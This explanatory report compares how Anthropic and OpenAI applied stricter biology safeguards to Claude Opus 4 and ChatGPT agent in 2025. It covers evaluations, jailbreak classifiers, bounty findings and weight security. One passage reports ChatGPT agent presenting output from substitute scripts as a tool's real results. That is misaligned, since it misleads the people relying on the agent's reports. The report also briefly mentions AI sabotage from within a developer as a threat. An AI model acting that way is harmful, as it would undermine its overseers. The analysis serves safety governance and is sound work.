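# When AI developers apply stricter safeguards than their own thresholds require

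## Safety tiers, capability thresholds and what counts as exceeding them

A frontier safety policy is an AI developer's published rules for which safeguards it will apply to its models, based on their dangerous capabilities. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Most of the rules are conditional. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must apply certain safeguards before releasing it. Since May 2025, developers have repeatedly applied the stronger safeguards without establishing that a model had the relevant capability, usually because they could not rule it out. In some cases their own rules required this, while in others they did more than the rules required, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

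METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By late 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. California law now requires large developers to publish one. All twelve published policies describe measures against misuse of a released model, and eleven address theft of the model itself, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine.

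### From threat model to release

A developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might use an AI model to do harm, how they might do it, and what currently holds them back. In one of the most common threat models, a person with some scientific training wants to make a known biological weapon but lacks the practical skill. If a chatbot could supply that skill, more people could make the attempt. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards.

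Developers then run evaluations, which test whether the model has the ability in question. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on May 14, 2025, called for a full round of tests whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested. Anthropic defined that as either a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra training computation, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting since the last full round. Testers had to use versions of the model without refusal training, since a determined attacker might get around the refusals. They also had to allow for the tools and expert prompting such an attacker could use.

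The developer then makes a determination, a formal finding on whether the model has reached the threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, made this decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board of directors can reverse.

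If the policy calls for stronger safeguards, the developer builds them, tests whether they withstand attempts to defeat them, and writes up the results before deciding whether to release the model. A developer that cannot meet the standard in time has to hold the model back or find substitute safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 rules allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending questions on some subjects to a weaker model, and provided for withdrawing the model if those measures fell short. The company that wants to sell the model also writes the thresholds, picks the tests and judges the results. Outside experts can comment, but neither policy lets anyone outside the company decide.

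### Two systems of tiers

A safeguard tier is the set of measures that a policy attaches to a threshold. Anthropic called its tiers AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025, all its models ran under ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 is meant to guard against weapons misuse and model theft by sophisticated non-state attackers. One threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold was the ability to substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states, which Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, a tier it had not yet specified.

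OpenAI requires added safeguards at two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High capability as one that could widen existing paths to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented paths to it. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI applies the levels separately to biology and chemistry, to cybersecurity, and to AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well defended target without human help. The High threshold in biology is close to Anthropic's weapons threshold because both concern help to people with only basic training. In 2025, OpenAI had not worked out safeguards for Critical capabilities and committed to halting further development until it had. OpenAI's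 *Path to Astra* reports that the company first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026.

Anthropic's "ASL-3" is a set of protections, so Anthropic can run a model under ASL-3 without asserting anything about what the model can do. OpenAI's "High" is a rating of the model's capability. When OpenAI wants to apply the protections without giving a model that rating, it has to speak of *treating* the model as High, and readers easily drop the qualifier and assume the model was rated High.

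Both systems combine deployment safeguards with weight security. Deployment safeguards limit what people can do with a model the developer is running for them. OpenAI's list includes training the model to refuse and to withstand jailbreaks (prompts that trick it past its refusals), monitoring use to block requests and ban users, and giving sensitive abilities only to people it has vetted. Weight security protects the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, from theft. A developer can tighten a filter after release but cannot recover stolen weights, and a thief can run the model on other machines without the developer's filters and train away its refusals.

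A threshold need not trigger both security and deployment safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had the risks from misaligned models under control, but not the ASL-3 deployment measures. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement likewise requires only security controls. A claim that a company "applied the higher tier" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which safeguards the company applied.

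### Why a test seldom gives a yes or a no

Thresholds describe real-world events, such as a novice succeeding in making a weapon. Developers cannot test for these events directly, so they use substitutes, including questions about laboratory work, simulated break-ins, and trials in which volunteers do harmless tasks of similar difficulty. They then have to judge whether the results mean that a model has crossed the threshold.

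Capability tests can give stronger evidence that a model is below a threshold than that it has reached one. If a task is a necessary part of the dangerous ability, a model that fails it under rigorous testing very probably lacks the ability, while a model that succeeds may still lack other necessary parts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, says that some of the company's own tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

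Suppose that 100 models in a hypothetical group of 1,000 have a dangerous ability, and that 95 of them pass a test for it, along with 360 of the 900 models that lack it. About 21 percent of the 455 models that pass would have the ability, compared with under 1 percent of the 545 that fail. Failing the test therefore nearly rules out the ability, while passing leaves about a one-in-five chance that the model has it. That chance is far too low for the developer to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, but also far too high to dismiss.

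Estimates of a model's capabilities also become less certain after its release, as users find better prompts and build better tools around it, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. For a while, Anthropic tried to build in a fixed margin, and its first policy called for tests that would leave a buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up. In October 2024 the company conceded that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was reporting that it had become increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

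An evaluation can therefore end in three ways: the developer concludes that the model has reached the threshold, concludes that it is clearly below the threshold (a "rule-out"), or cannot conclude either. As models improve, more of them fall into the third group, and the two companies have different policies for that group.

### Four situations

Precautionary application means applying a higher safety tier without having determined that the model has reached the threshold. Over-compliance is narrower and means doing more than the text of the policy required. Which term fits a case depends on what the developer had found about the model and what its policy required given that finding.

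| Situation | The developer's finding | What the policy requires | Over-compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met threshold | The model has reached the threshold | The stricter tier | No |
| Failed rule-out | Neither reached nor ruled out | The stricter tier, under an explicit clause | No |
| Free choice | No finding that the model has reached the threshold | No more than the existing tier | Yes |
| Uncovered risk | A danger for which the policy has no threshold | Nothing specific | Yes |

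Anthropic's 2025 policy explicitly required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold, even allowing for ordinary progress in prompting and fine-tuning. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which meant moving to ASL-3 while checking that the model did not need ASL-4. In a footnote, Anthropic expected that it might be unable to rule out the threshold for "a substantial period", even for models not demonstrably near it. Adopting ASL-3 under this clause is cautious, but it counts as complying with the policy because the policy already requires that caution.

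Anthropic has described the clause as both an obligation and a permission. In its May 2025 announcement of ASL-3 protections, Anthropic wrote that it must apply the higher standard when it has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. It later wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than it is sure is needed. The two statements are most consistent if Anthropic acted before completing its assessment, because the policy required the higher standard only once the full tests had failed to show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

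OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has no such clause. After reading the test results, the Safety Advisory Group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. If a model looks likely to cross, OpenAI promises to *start work* on safeguards before any formal determination, a weaker promise than releasing the model only with those safeguards in place. Under that text, OpenAI is free to choose whether to treat an uncertain model as High. OpenAI later wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that "out of an abundance of caution" it had treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. It gave this as an example of a safety margin it had used, without committing in that sentence to do the same next time.

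One objection to this reading of OpenAI's rules is that the advisory group must use holistic judgment on all the evidence, so it could find a threshold crossed on evidence that another company would call inconclusive, and the case would then count as a met threshold. The best guide is the company's own announcement. The threshold counts as met if the company announced that it had determined this, and the safeguards count as voluntary if the company said it had not made that determination but was acting anyway.

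Some risks have no threshold because developers set thresholds only for dangers they think they can define. In 2025 Anthropic had none for cyberattacks. It listed them as a capability to investigate, saying it did not yet know where the line should fall or whether defenders would gain as much as attackers. It committed only to considering tiered access or phased release, so actually restricting access would have gone beyond the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified in its policy that it remains free to pause development or take other steps even where the policy does not require them.

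Loose wording makes parts of this scheme unclear. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on a web forum, objects that the text fixes no level of assurance and so is not much of a commitment. The objection matters when judging the strength of safeguards, because nobody can measure how far a company has exceeded a rule that sets no clear minimum. It matters less in most of the disputed cases, which are about whether the rule applied at all.

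The rules also change, so a case has to be judged by the version in force at the time. Anthropic issued nine numbered versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect on July 8, centers on risk reports and a safety roadmap and has notes on the ASLs in an appendix. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework.

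A single hypothetical model could go through all four situations. Suppose a developer called Calder has trained a model called Heron. Calder's policy has a biology threshold with a clause like Anthropic's and a cyberattack threshold without one, and it doesn't mention political manipulation.

In March, Calder's model Heron solves 60 percent of a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems. Practicing virologists score about 75 percent, and Calder had decided beforehand that a score under 40 percent would rule out the biology threshold. Calder's reviewers cannot agree on whether Heron would be of real help to a novice, so Calder releases it under the stricter biology tier. Calder's own rules require this when it cannot rule the threshold out, although its press release makes the decision sound generous.

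In the same week, Heron completes some simulated break-ins but not others. Calder makes no determination on cyberattacks, and its policy would let it release the model with ordinary safeguards. It chooses to add closer monitoring and identity checks anyway. The same release therefore meets the policy's requirements on biology and exceeds them on cyberattacks.

In June, Calder runs a trial in which novices using Heron finish laboratory work that novices using only a search engine fail to finish. Calder then determines that Heron has reached the biology threshold. The filters and weight security are unchanged since March and users notice no difference, but the case now counts as a met threshold.

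In August, staff find that Heron writes unusually persuasive political messages, and Calder limits bulk messaging to vetted customers until an election is over. No tier covers this, so Calder is again doing more than its policy requires. If Calder adds a manipulation threshold to the next version of the policy and attaches this restriction to it, applying the restriction to a later model that reaches the threshold would be ordinary compliance.

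## Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4 was the first Claude model to run under ASL-3, while Sonnet 4 ran under ASL-2, as every earlier Claude model had. The weapons threshold for ASL-3 concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but applied ASL-3 because it could not rule that out.

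Anthropic had settled on ASL-3 before it finished testing Opus 4. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published alongside the model, the decision followed the launch of Claude Sonnet 3.7 earlier that year. Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to suffice, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected a model in the near future to approach or cross the threshold. It therefore decided to give its next top model the ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. It expected the protections to need a good deal of refinement and wanted them working before it had to rely on them.

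### What the tests showed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models distinguishes rule-out tests from "rule-in" tests, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold and are harder to run because they usually need human volunteers. Anthropic relied mostly on rule-out tests and concentrated on biology. It ran no chemical tests of its own, and it left nuclear and radiological testing to a US government agency and does not publish the results.

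The closest thing to a direct measurement was a trial in which Anthropic hired outside participants, in groups of eight to ten, and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm with biosecurity specialists, graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. The "uplift", which is a group's score divided by the control group's, was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 under the same rubric.

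Anthropic's threat analysis set the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8. Opus 4's uplift was below that limit, but the company judged the result too close to rule out unacceptable risk. The scores support that caution. The control group averaged 25 percent, so an average of 70 percent would have reached the limit. The Opus 4 group averaged 63 percent, seven points short, with a reported margin of 13 points either way.

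The trial was much less suited to showing that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic associated significant additional risk with an uplift of 5 (or a "raw uplift" of 0.8), but five times the control group's score would have exceeded the maximum score. All the participants also made critical errors in their plans, although Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that those with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer.

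Other tests gave mixed results. The long virology tasks required a model to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. A score below 50 percent counted as a rule-out, and a score above 80 percent counted as a rule-in.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift over the internet alone | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
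| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Rule-out below 50%; rule-in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | Rule-out below 50%; rule-in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing viral DNA that evades screening by suppliers | Full success for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |

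Opus 4 scored above the rule-in threshold on one virology task, between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on the other, and far below the threshold on the weapons knowledge test. Sonnet 3.7 had done slightly better on the knowledge test, with 18 of 33, but Anthropic considered that test unreliable because people graded it. Deloitte's specialists also questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the acquisition process but still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

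Opus 4 knew more than Sonnet 3.7 about some areas of biology, though it did no better on the weapons questions. It was also better at using tools and completing long tasks, the abilities Anthropic thinks create most of the danger. Several outside testers told the company that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. These findings, together with the trial result, are why Anthropic could rule out that Sonnet 3.7 had reached the threshold but could not do so for Opus 4.

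The decision on Sonnet 4 is harder to follow. The model scored between the two cutoffs on both virology tasks, which under Anthropic's own scheme called for further evaluation, yet the company ruled out that it had reached the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic relied on the low uplift in the trial and on Deloitte's view that Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7. It acknowledged that the trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, and it planned more tests but did not expect them to change the outcome. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a series of forum posts (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025), doubted that Anthropic could rule out the threshold for Sonnet 4 and other weaker models, given how little anyone understands about the help they give amateurs. If he is right, Anthropic was too lenient with Sonnet 4 in the same week that it applied stricter safeguards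 to Opus 4 as a precaution.

All of this evidence is indirect. In June 2025, Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether tests of this kind capture the danger of amateurs developing bioweapons. Anthropic had already acknowledged in the system card that it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift. Its only laboratory trial by then, a 2024 pilot with eight people and fairly basic procedures, had found no benefit from Claude. The pilot was too small to be conclusive, and the participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well, which weakens the argument that novices lack the hands-on skill to use a chatbot's advice.

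Other companies had published less. That July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven developers in *Human uplift trials* (2025) and could list such a trial only for Anthropic.

### What Anthropic switched on

Anthropic's biosecurity advisers thought a chatbot would be most dangerous when answering questions over many sessions of a long project. The company therefore aimed its deployment safeguards at "universal jailbreaks", prompting strategies that get past a model's protections reliably enough to keep such a project going. It did not try to stop people from looking up single facts available elsewhere, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

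The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' prompts and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that might be acceptable but relate to the threat. It had a model generate examples of each, then trained the classifiers on them. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The ASL-3 safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic reran its biology-related test prompts. The company acknowledged that the classifiers added computing costs and would sometimes block legitimate questions.

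Anthropic still expected some jailbreaks to succeed, so it added ways to find them. Slower monitoring systems scan conversations afterward, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. A bounty program pays researchers who report a universal jailbreak. Before the launch, Anthropic ran a version of the program with HackerOne, a company that organizes such programs, using the new classifiers to guard Sonnet 3.7. This and other testing found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it found remedies. For each new jailbreak found, Anthropic uses a language model to write many variations and trains a classifier to block them, aiming to finish within days or weeks. Organizations with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions from some of the blocking, and Anthropic continues to monitor those it approves.

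Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, most of them established practice at other security-conscious companies. An employee who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software. Changes to the code that protects the weights need extra review.

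Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure it considers more unusual. The weights are a very large file, so a low limit makes them hard to steal. If the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy out one terabyte. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hopes eventually to set them so low that it would probably detect a theft before the thief had finished, even if the thief had broken into much of the rest of its network.

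The ASL-3 standard is not meant to stop government hackers who target Anthropic specifically, or the handful of private groups with comparable resources. In its policy, Anthropic expected that roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees would have to work on security, and it reported 5.2 percent, counting "security-adjacent" roles.

### Did the policy require it?

In its announcement, Anthropic described the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 both as required by its policy and as a precaution the policy allowed. Applying them would be over-compliance only if the policy did not require them.

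Anthropic's use of ASL-3 safeguards could reasonably be called voluntary. Anthropic chose them before it had finished testing Opus 4, and at launch it was still evaluating whether the model needed them. The "act as though" clause applies only after comprehensive testing, so an unfinished assessment arguably does not trigger it. The policy's footnote on long periods of uncertainty also describes Anthropic as *choosing* to implement the safeguards.

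Anthropic could not have released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-2 on May 22 without breaking its own policy. Version 2.2 of the policy, in force since May 14, allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds for ASL-2 to be appropriate, or if Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed that the model did not need ASL-4. Anthropic could not say that Opus 4 was far enough from the weapons threshold to meet the first condition, and the policy made no exception for a model whose assessment was still under way.

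The system card supports the same conclusion. Its chapter on *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) evaluations opens with the line "RSP safeguards required for Claude Opus 4: ASL-3 Standard". Anthropic also reports there that it made the precautionary decision because its evaluations could not conclusively rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That finding is very close to the one that triggers the "act as though" clause.

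Anthropic therefore followed its policy, and did not exceed it, when it ran Opus 4 under ASL-3. It had earlier chosen to spend months building safeguards that no released model yet needed. That preparation deserves credit as foresight, because without it Anthropic would have had to delay Opus 4 or find interim measures that gave the same assurance.

Anthropic had discretion over what counts as "sufficiently far" below a threshold. A less careful company could have declared the threshold ruled out because the uplift of 2.53 was under 2.8. Anthropic judged cautiously for Opus 4 and, on weaker grounds, permissively for Sonnet 4.

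### The amendment of May 14

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed what the ASL-3 security standard required to prevent theft by the company's own staff. Under version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Under version 2.2, it promised controls against "basic" insider risk and excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

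The new definitions classify insiders by their access to the systems that process model weights, not by their skill. A basic insider has no access to those systems, while a sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued in the changelog that the weapons threshold is about large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft of the model's weights. It added that few employees could carry out such a theft. The same security standard applies to the threshold for automating AI research, but Anthropic argued that the main danger there is an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which does not generally depend on stolen weights.

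Greenblatt, who published the criticism the day after the launch, welcomed the new safeguards but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". Anthropic had not said how many employees the exclusion covered, and Greenblatt suspected that it could be a large share of the technical staff. He also questioned whether a company that doesn't aim to protect itself against its own staff can be well protected against organized criminals, since they routinely break in by taking over an employee's account. He was somewhat sympathetic to the view that theft matters little for amateur weapons-making, but he strongly disagreed about AI research, where stolen weights could greatly speed up a hostile or less careful developer.

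Greenblatt's most serious concern was that Anthropic might have broken its own policy. The policy required ASL-3 security, or an equivalent stopgap, from the moment Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the threshold. If it reached that conclusion before May 14, and its security at the time met only the weaker standard, it was out of compliance until the amendment took effect. Greenblatt did not claim to know that this had happened, and he suggested innocent explanations, including that Anthropic had used temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know when Anthropic reached its conclusion and what security it had in place then.

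Some of the new controls still apply to the excluded employees. An insider who can request access to the weights needs a second person's approval, and the limit on outbound data slows theft by insiders as much as by outsiders. Anthropic's security may therefore have been better than the amended standard required. But Anthropic's leaders certify security against the written standard, and they no longer had to show that these controls would stop such an insider. The amendment also complicates the claim that Anthropic moved Opus 4 to a higher tier, because the company had just made that tier easier to reach. Greenblatt added that other companies' security commitments were worse and that a temporary shortfall for Opus 4 did not seem to him a very big deal.

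### The promise to define ASL-4

The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) made a separate complaint in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, committed the company to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Opus 4 was now running under ASL-3, but the policy still did not describe the ASL-4 safeguards.

A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that since October 2024 the levels had referred to sets of safeguards rather than models. Anthropic later added that the current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. It did, and the company had checked Opus 4 against them before release. Lovely replied that the 2023 promise had been more specific. Anthropic had promised to define both the thresholds and "warning sign evaluations" for the next level before it trained an ASL-3 model.

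The documents support Lovely on the main point. In the changelog for version 2.1, dated March 31, 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had decided to drop its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It explained that thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so it would reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic disclosed the change, but not prominently. The version 2.1 entry on its public page of policy updates describes the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds but not the one it replaced.

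The change meant that, under its policy, Anthropic could release Opus 4 only if it could rule out the need for ASL-4, the level that concerns help to state weapons programs. Anthropic had a biosecurity expert question the model for two days and found no overall improvement over Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. On a set of creative biology questions, it averaged 0.45 against 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7, but nobody knew what score should cause concern, and Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence. The conclusion that Opus 4 was far from ASL-4 is plausible on these results, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had published the tests and pass marks beforehand, as it had promised in 2023.

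### No determination since

Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, but it kept them and extended them to the model's successor, Claude Opus 4.1. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* puts ruling out ASL-4 first among the weapons tests and lists the automated ASL-3 tests as additional. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had so far applied the classifiers only to the Opus 4 family, again as a precaution. For a later Claude model, Anthropic ran a new virology uplift trial aimed at ASL-4 and had a US government testing center question the model further at that level. Its focus had moved to ASL-4, though it had not said whether its models had crossed the ASL-3 threshold.

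When Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3 in February 2026, it wrote that its models had clearly approached some thresholds but that it was still substantially uncertain whether they had definitively passed them. The models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, hoping for a clearer answer. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

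## ChatGPT agent and Gemini: biology safeguards from mid-2025 on

Eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI applied its own stronger biology safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI had not shown that the model was dangerous and, unlike Anthropic, had no rule that required the safeguards. Two weeks later, Google DeepMind faced the same uncertainty about whether a model was dangerous, under a framework that sets a warning line below each threshold.

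### The June warning

In a June 2025 footnote quoted by the technology news site BGR, OpenAI wrote that a model meets its High threshold for biology if it could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" and so enable them to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI added that it would not release such a model until it was confident it had reduced the risks enough. The Critical level covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

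The footnote came from OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on June 18. On the same day, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the High threshold. OpenAI still placed o3, one of its most advanced reasoning models, below that threshold. The company did not say when a successor would reach it, but was already doing more testing and adding precautions. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears 'High' Capability Threshold in Biology* reported that the company thought it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

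### The decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. It announced in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT agent was a little better. OpenAI believed that several recent gains, each of which could look minor in isolation, could together bring a model to the threshold. A company that compares each model only with the previous one might therefore never see a gain large enough to prompt stricter safeguards.

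The test results are consistent with a model near the threshold. On 108 questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent scored higher than earlier models but below 42 percent, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates. Another set of questions tested tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. Every model scored above 63 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above 80 percent, the score the experts would have earned by pooling their answers. On 350 virology questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors. The virology test was no longer much use for showing that a model was below the threshold, since even the older GPT-4o scored above the human average of 40 percent.

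ChatGPT agent's clearest gains were on tasks that require searching many sources. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, chose ten very hard questions whose answers are scattered across the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. ChatGPT agent also failed on 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually got wrong. It partly completed a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen by evading a control, and it got past an error that tended to stop earlier models. But when SecureBio asked it to use a protein design tool, it could not install the tool, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results.

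OpenAI also had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields, who are more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's threshold, because they already have laboratory experience and judgment. An undergraduate would still lack practical skills, and the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. The experts did worry, however, about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

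On this evidence, OpenAI could have defended a finding that the model was below High, and could have released it on that basis under its framework. Its Safety Advisory Group instead recommended the High safeguards, which makes ChatGPT agent a case of over-compliance, unlike Claude Opus 4. OpenAI also went beyond the High threshold, which covers only help to novices. Outside experts had warned that a model might directly help *experts* create, modify and use known biological agents, and OpenAI says it addressed this danger before launch too.

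### The safeguards and how they held up

OpenAI concluded from its threat model that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, so, like Anthropic, it focused on universal jailbreaks. It sorted biological content into three categories: help with weapons that has hardly any legitimate use, detailed help with risky work that could also serve medicine, and general explanation. It trained the model to refuse the first and to answer the second only in general terms.

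Two further models monitor all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, including users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. The first is a fast classifier that flags anything related to biology. The second is a slower reasoning model that determines which category the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. In tests, the classifier caught 96 percent of biology content, and about a quarter of what it flagged was unrelated to biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught 84 percent of the dangerous content, and 35 percent of its flags were mistaken. OpenAI deliberately accepted more false alarms in order to miss less.

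In addition to the filters, OpenAI reviews suspicious accounts, bans users and may notify the police in extreme cases. It opened a bounty program for universal jailbreaks and planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version. It described its protection of the model weights only in general terms.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing. It warned that the defenses relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It also found ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

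OpenAI then ran a trial with novices, mostly contractors with scientific or technical training outside biology. They took one-hour quizzes about producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. They used ordinary resources such as search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. The average score on abrin was 44.7 percent without the model and 50.5 percent with it. On anthrax, it was 37.8 percent without the model and 36.9 percent with it.

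OpenAI had designed the trial to detect a large benefit, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. It tested whether the benefit exceeded that size and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Because the test was one-sided, these results are evidence that the benefit was smaller than 0.6, with p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01 for that claim. A modest benefit remains possible, particularly for abrin. But the participants used the product with its safeguards on, so the trial measured how much the safeguarded product could help a novice and could not settle whether the underlying model had reached High.

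### Praise, and the case that OpenAI overstated the risk

The warmest response came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In an article for NTI, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for acting "even without definitive evidence of risk" and wanted other developers to make the same caution standard practice. But Teran was unsure how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for the less restricted version, and how quickly the company would catch someone trying to misuse the model.

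Teran also wrote that OpenAI had *classified* the model as High, which drops the distinction OpenAI had drawn. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) went a little further, presenting a danger that OpenAI had been unable to rule out as one it had found. The article itself said only that the model might raise the risk.

A skeptic could argue from OpenAI's own results that the company overstated the danger. ChatGPT agent was no better than older models at virology, scored below the typical scientist at fixing protocols, and made mistakes that would delay an attacker by months. The version with safeguards gave novices no large advantage on a written quiz, which is far easier than growing a pathogen. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) similarly cautions that a real attack of this kind takes specialized skills and restricted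 materials, and that attempts are prone to fail.

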